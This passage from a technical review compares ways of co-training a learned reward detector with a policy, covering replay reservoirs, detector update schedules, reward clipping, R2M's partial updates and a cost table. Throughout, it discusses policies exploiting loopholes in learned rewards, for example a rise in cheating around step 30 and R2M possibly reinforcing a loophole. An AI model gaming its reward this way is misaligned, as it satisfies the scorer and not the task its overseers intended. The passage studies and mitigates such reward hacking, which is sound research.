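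Singh and colleagues avoid this by saving only states and actions and computing the reward with the current detector each time the policy trains on them. This corrects the rewards but not everything the agent has learned from them. Their algorithm also trains a critic, which estimates the future reward from each state. If the loophole is ten steps away and the discount is 0.99, the critic will have learned a value of about 0.90 for the current state. When the reward for the loophole drops to zero, that estimate stays too high until further training carries the correction back through all ten steps.

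Language-model training can avoid the problem of old rewards. *Right in the Right Way* discards each batch of answers after one policy update, so it must generate new answers for the next one. GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt that the same detector has scored, so if the detector lowers all their scores by the same amount, the comparison does not change.

The detector, by contrast, needs to keep training on old attempts. Otherwise, it may start accepting a loophole again once the policy has abandoned it. The policy may then return to the loophole, and the two networks can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

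The reservoir in *Right in the Right Way* is meant to break the cycle. It keeps a roughly uniform random sample of all the policy's correct answers so far. Suppose that a fifth of the answers exploited a loophole during the first 20 steps of training and none did afterwards. At step 200, these answers still make up 2% of the reservoir, so a batch that draws 256 negatives from it contains about five. By step 2,000, they appear about once every two batches on average. A buffer of recent answers would have lost them all long before then.

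Including old attempts among the negatives also reduces the penalty on success. In an earlier example, success made up 30% of the examples and 90% of a skilled policy's attempts, and scored only 0.25. If half of the negatives instead come from a time when the policy succeeded in 10% of its attempts, success makes up 50% of the negatives and scores 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38. But a new loophole then makes up only half as large a share of the negatives, so training lowers the detector's score for it by less.

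Old attempts also create a theoretical problem for VICE. Its discriminator uses the current policy's action probabilities, which assumes that the negatives come from that policy. Strictly, each old attempt should carry a weight to correct for the mismatch. Singh and colleagues omit these weights, citing earlier research which found that adversarial methods can work without them.

### How often to update the detector

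The recent language-model and music methods follow quite different schedules, as the table shows.

| | R-AIRL | *Right in the Right Way* | Music accompaniment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 250 steps, detector only | 20 steps, detector only | 200 steps, one detector update per five policy updates |
| Detector updates afterwards | Three per policy update | One per policy update, if accuracy is below 80% | Only while the recent adversarial reward averages above 1.0 |
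| Source of negatives | Last 50 batches | Half recent, half from all of training | Current policy |

A warm-up keeps the policy from training on the scores of an untrained detector. If the warm-up lasts too long, the detector is already much stronger than the policy when adversarial training begins.

The schedules after the warm-up differ because Fanconi and colleagues worry that the detector will lag, while Wu and colleagues, who trained the musical accompanist, worry more that it will get too far ahead. Fanconi and colleagues argue that a single update per policy step leaves the detector undertrained, which makes the reward noisy and easy to exploit. The difference may come from the detector's task. The music detector can succeed just by recognising the policy's style, which is easy when the policy repeats a few chords. Fanconi and colleagues prevent this by counting the policy's solutions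 as positive when they reach the expert's answer.

Wu and colleagues' limit is also stricter than the one in *Right in the Right Way*, which trains its detector until it reaches 80% accuracy. Wu and colleagues' adversarial reward, −log(1 − D), reaches the limit of 1.0 at a score of 0.63, so their detector trains only when it already rates the policy's chords as more likely real than generated. They also reduce overfitting with label smoothing, which replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values.

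Both rules can delay the correction of a loophole because they rely on averages. Suppose a discriminator accepts every answer that exploits a new loophole and rejects all of the policy's other answers. Its accuracy on the policy's answers stays at or above 80% until more than a fifth of them exploit the loophole, and until then the program skips the updates that would close it. This delay may have contributed to the brief rise in cheating around step 30 in *Right in the Right Way*, though the paper does not test this.

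### Limiting the reward and the network

Weight clipping is another way to limit the damage the detector can do between updates. It keeps every weight within a fixed range, so that the detector's output cannot change too steeply from one state to the next. The method comes from the Wasserstein GAN, a variant of the adversarial game whose discriminator outputs a score with no upper limit instead of a probability. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that this variant could make their training more stable, but they have not tried it.

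They use reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards. Their reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the detector's score, so a limit of ±3 gives a score of 0.999 the same reward as one of 0.953. They tested whether clipping matters using a small Llama model on arithmetic problems, with the other techniques left in place.

| Range of rewards allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
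| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| No limit | 58% |

The margins of error are about 2 points and the results follow no trend, so clipping seems to add little once the other techniques are in use. Fanconi and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They did not remove the warm-up, the buffer or the extra detector steps one at a time, so their results don't show which of these is necessary.

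The choice of labels had a much larger effect. A small Qwen model reached 31% accuracy when all of the policy's solutions were labeled negative, and 56% when those that agreed with the expert's answer were labeled positive. Careful balancing may therefore achieve little if the detector's training data mislabel success.

To limit the reward, *Right in the Right Way* uses the discriminator's score D directly, which always lies between 0 and 1. The main alternative, log D − log(1 − D), can be negative, which is harmful when the discriminator affects the reward only for correct answers. A correct answer with a score of 0.1 would earn −2.20 while a wrong answer earns 0, so the policy would earn more by answering incorrectly. Another alternative, the square root of D/(1 − D), is never negative, but it rises from 1 at a score of 0.5 to about 32 at 0.999. A single answer with that score could dominate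 a policy update. These arguments are mathematical, and all the paper's experiments use D.

None of this makes training fully stable. *Right in the Right Way* reports that engineering effort reduced the instability but did not eliminate it, and Fanconi and colleagues still saw occasional collapses when they rewarded every token.

### Updating only a small part of the detector

A detector for language models is often as large as the policy, so retraining all of it at every step takes a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which needs less compute. It freezes the reward model's language network and updates only a small added module and the scoring head, the last layer, which produces the score. For each answer, the module takes as input the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes while processing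 the text. These give the reward model information about how the policy is changing.

The policy computes these states anyway, so collecting them takes little extra computation. At first the reward model relies on its own processing of the answer, and the program gradually gives more weight to the new module so that the module has time to learn. Before any updates, adding the module lowered the reward model's accuracy on a test set of ranked answer pairs from 72.3% to about 69%. After training, accuracy was 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another.

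The next table shows how often a judge preferred the trained policies' answers to a reference model's, after correcting for length.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Fixed, with further training on ranked answer pairs | 22.8% | 30.5% |
| Scoring head updated | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% |

Updating the head alone helped slightly more than further training beforehand, and adding the hidden states improved the result further. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the Llama policy's result fell to 25.4%, below the fixed model's. The policy must therefore have benefited from the information in the states, not just from the extra parameters.

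R2M uses no new labels, so it may reinforce the reward model's errors. After each policy update, it trains the reward model to widen the gap between the answers that the model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. A discriminator that counts every attempt as a failure would learn to lower the score of a high-scoring loophole, but R2M may treat the loophole as the better answer and raise its score further. The outside judge's verdicts suggest that this did not dominate here, and the Llama policy's answers were shorter than with the fixed reward model. However, the dialogue runs used only about 51,000 answers, which left less time for such an error to grow.

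### Costs by method

Co-training also makes it harder to know when to stop training, because a rising reward may only mean that the detector now gives the same behavior a higher score. Fanconi and colleagues kept the version of each policy with the best accuracy on a validation set, which requires an answer key. The table does not count the answer key or automatic checkers. It includes the fixed classifier in *PAKT* for comparison. "Extra models" are those trained in addition to the policy and its critic.

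| Method | Positive examples | Human labels | Extra models trained | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE | About 130,000 for 990 instructions | 0 | 1 | Share of attempts kept as negatives |
| VICE, from images | About 50,000 per task | 0 | 1 | Type of query, smoothing |
| VICE-RAQ, Singh and colleagues | 80 per task | 25–75 per task | 1 | Query interval, mixup strength |
| Positive-unlabeled rewards, Xu and Denil | 50–200 recordings per task | 0 | 1 | Assumed success rate η |
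| MURAL, Li and colleagues | 150 per task | 0 | 1 | Network size, distance weighting |
| R-AIRL, Fanconi and colleagues | About 7,000 for medicine | 0 | 1, as large as the policy | Reward density, warm-up, buffer, detector steps, clipping |
| *Right in the Right Way* | 15,000–25,000 per task | 0 | 1, as large as the policy | Warm-up, accuracy threshold, buffers, detector's input |
| Music accompaniment, Wu and colleagues | 3 song collections | 0 | 1 discriminator, 8 harmony models | Warm-up, update ratio, reward threshold, label smoothing |
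| R2M, Huang and colleagues | 0 beyond the original reward model's data | 0 new | 1 small module and a scoring head | Module width, loss weights, mixing schedule |
| Fixed classifier, *PAKT* | About 1,500 per task | About 3,000 recorded negatives per task | 1 | None for balance |
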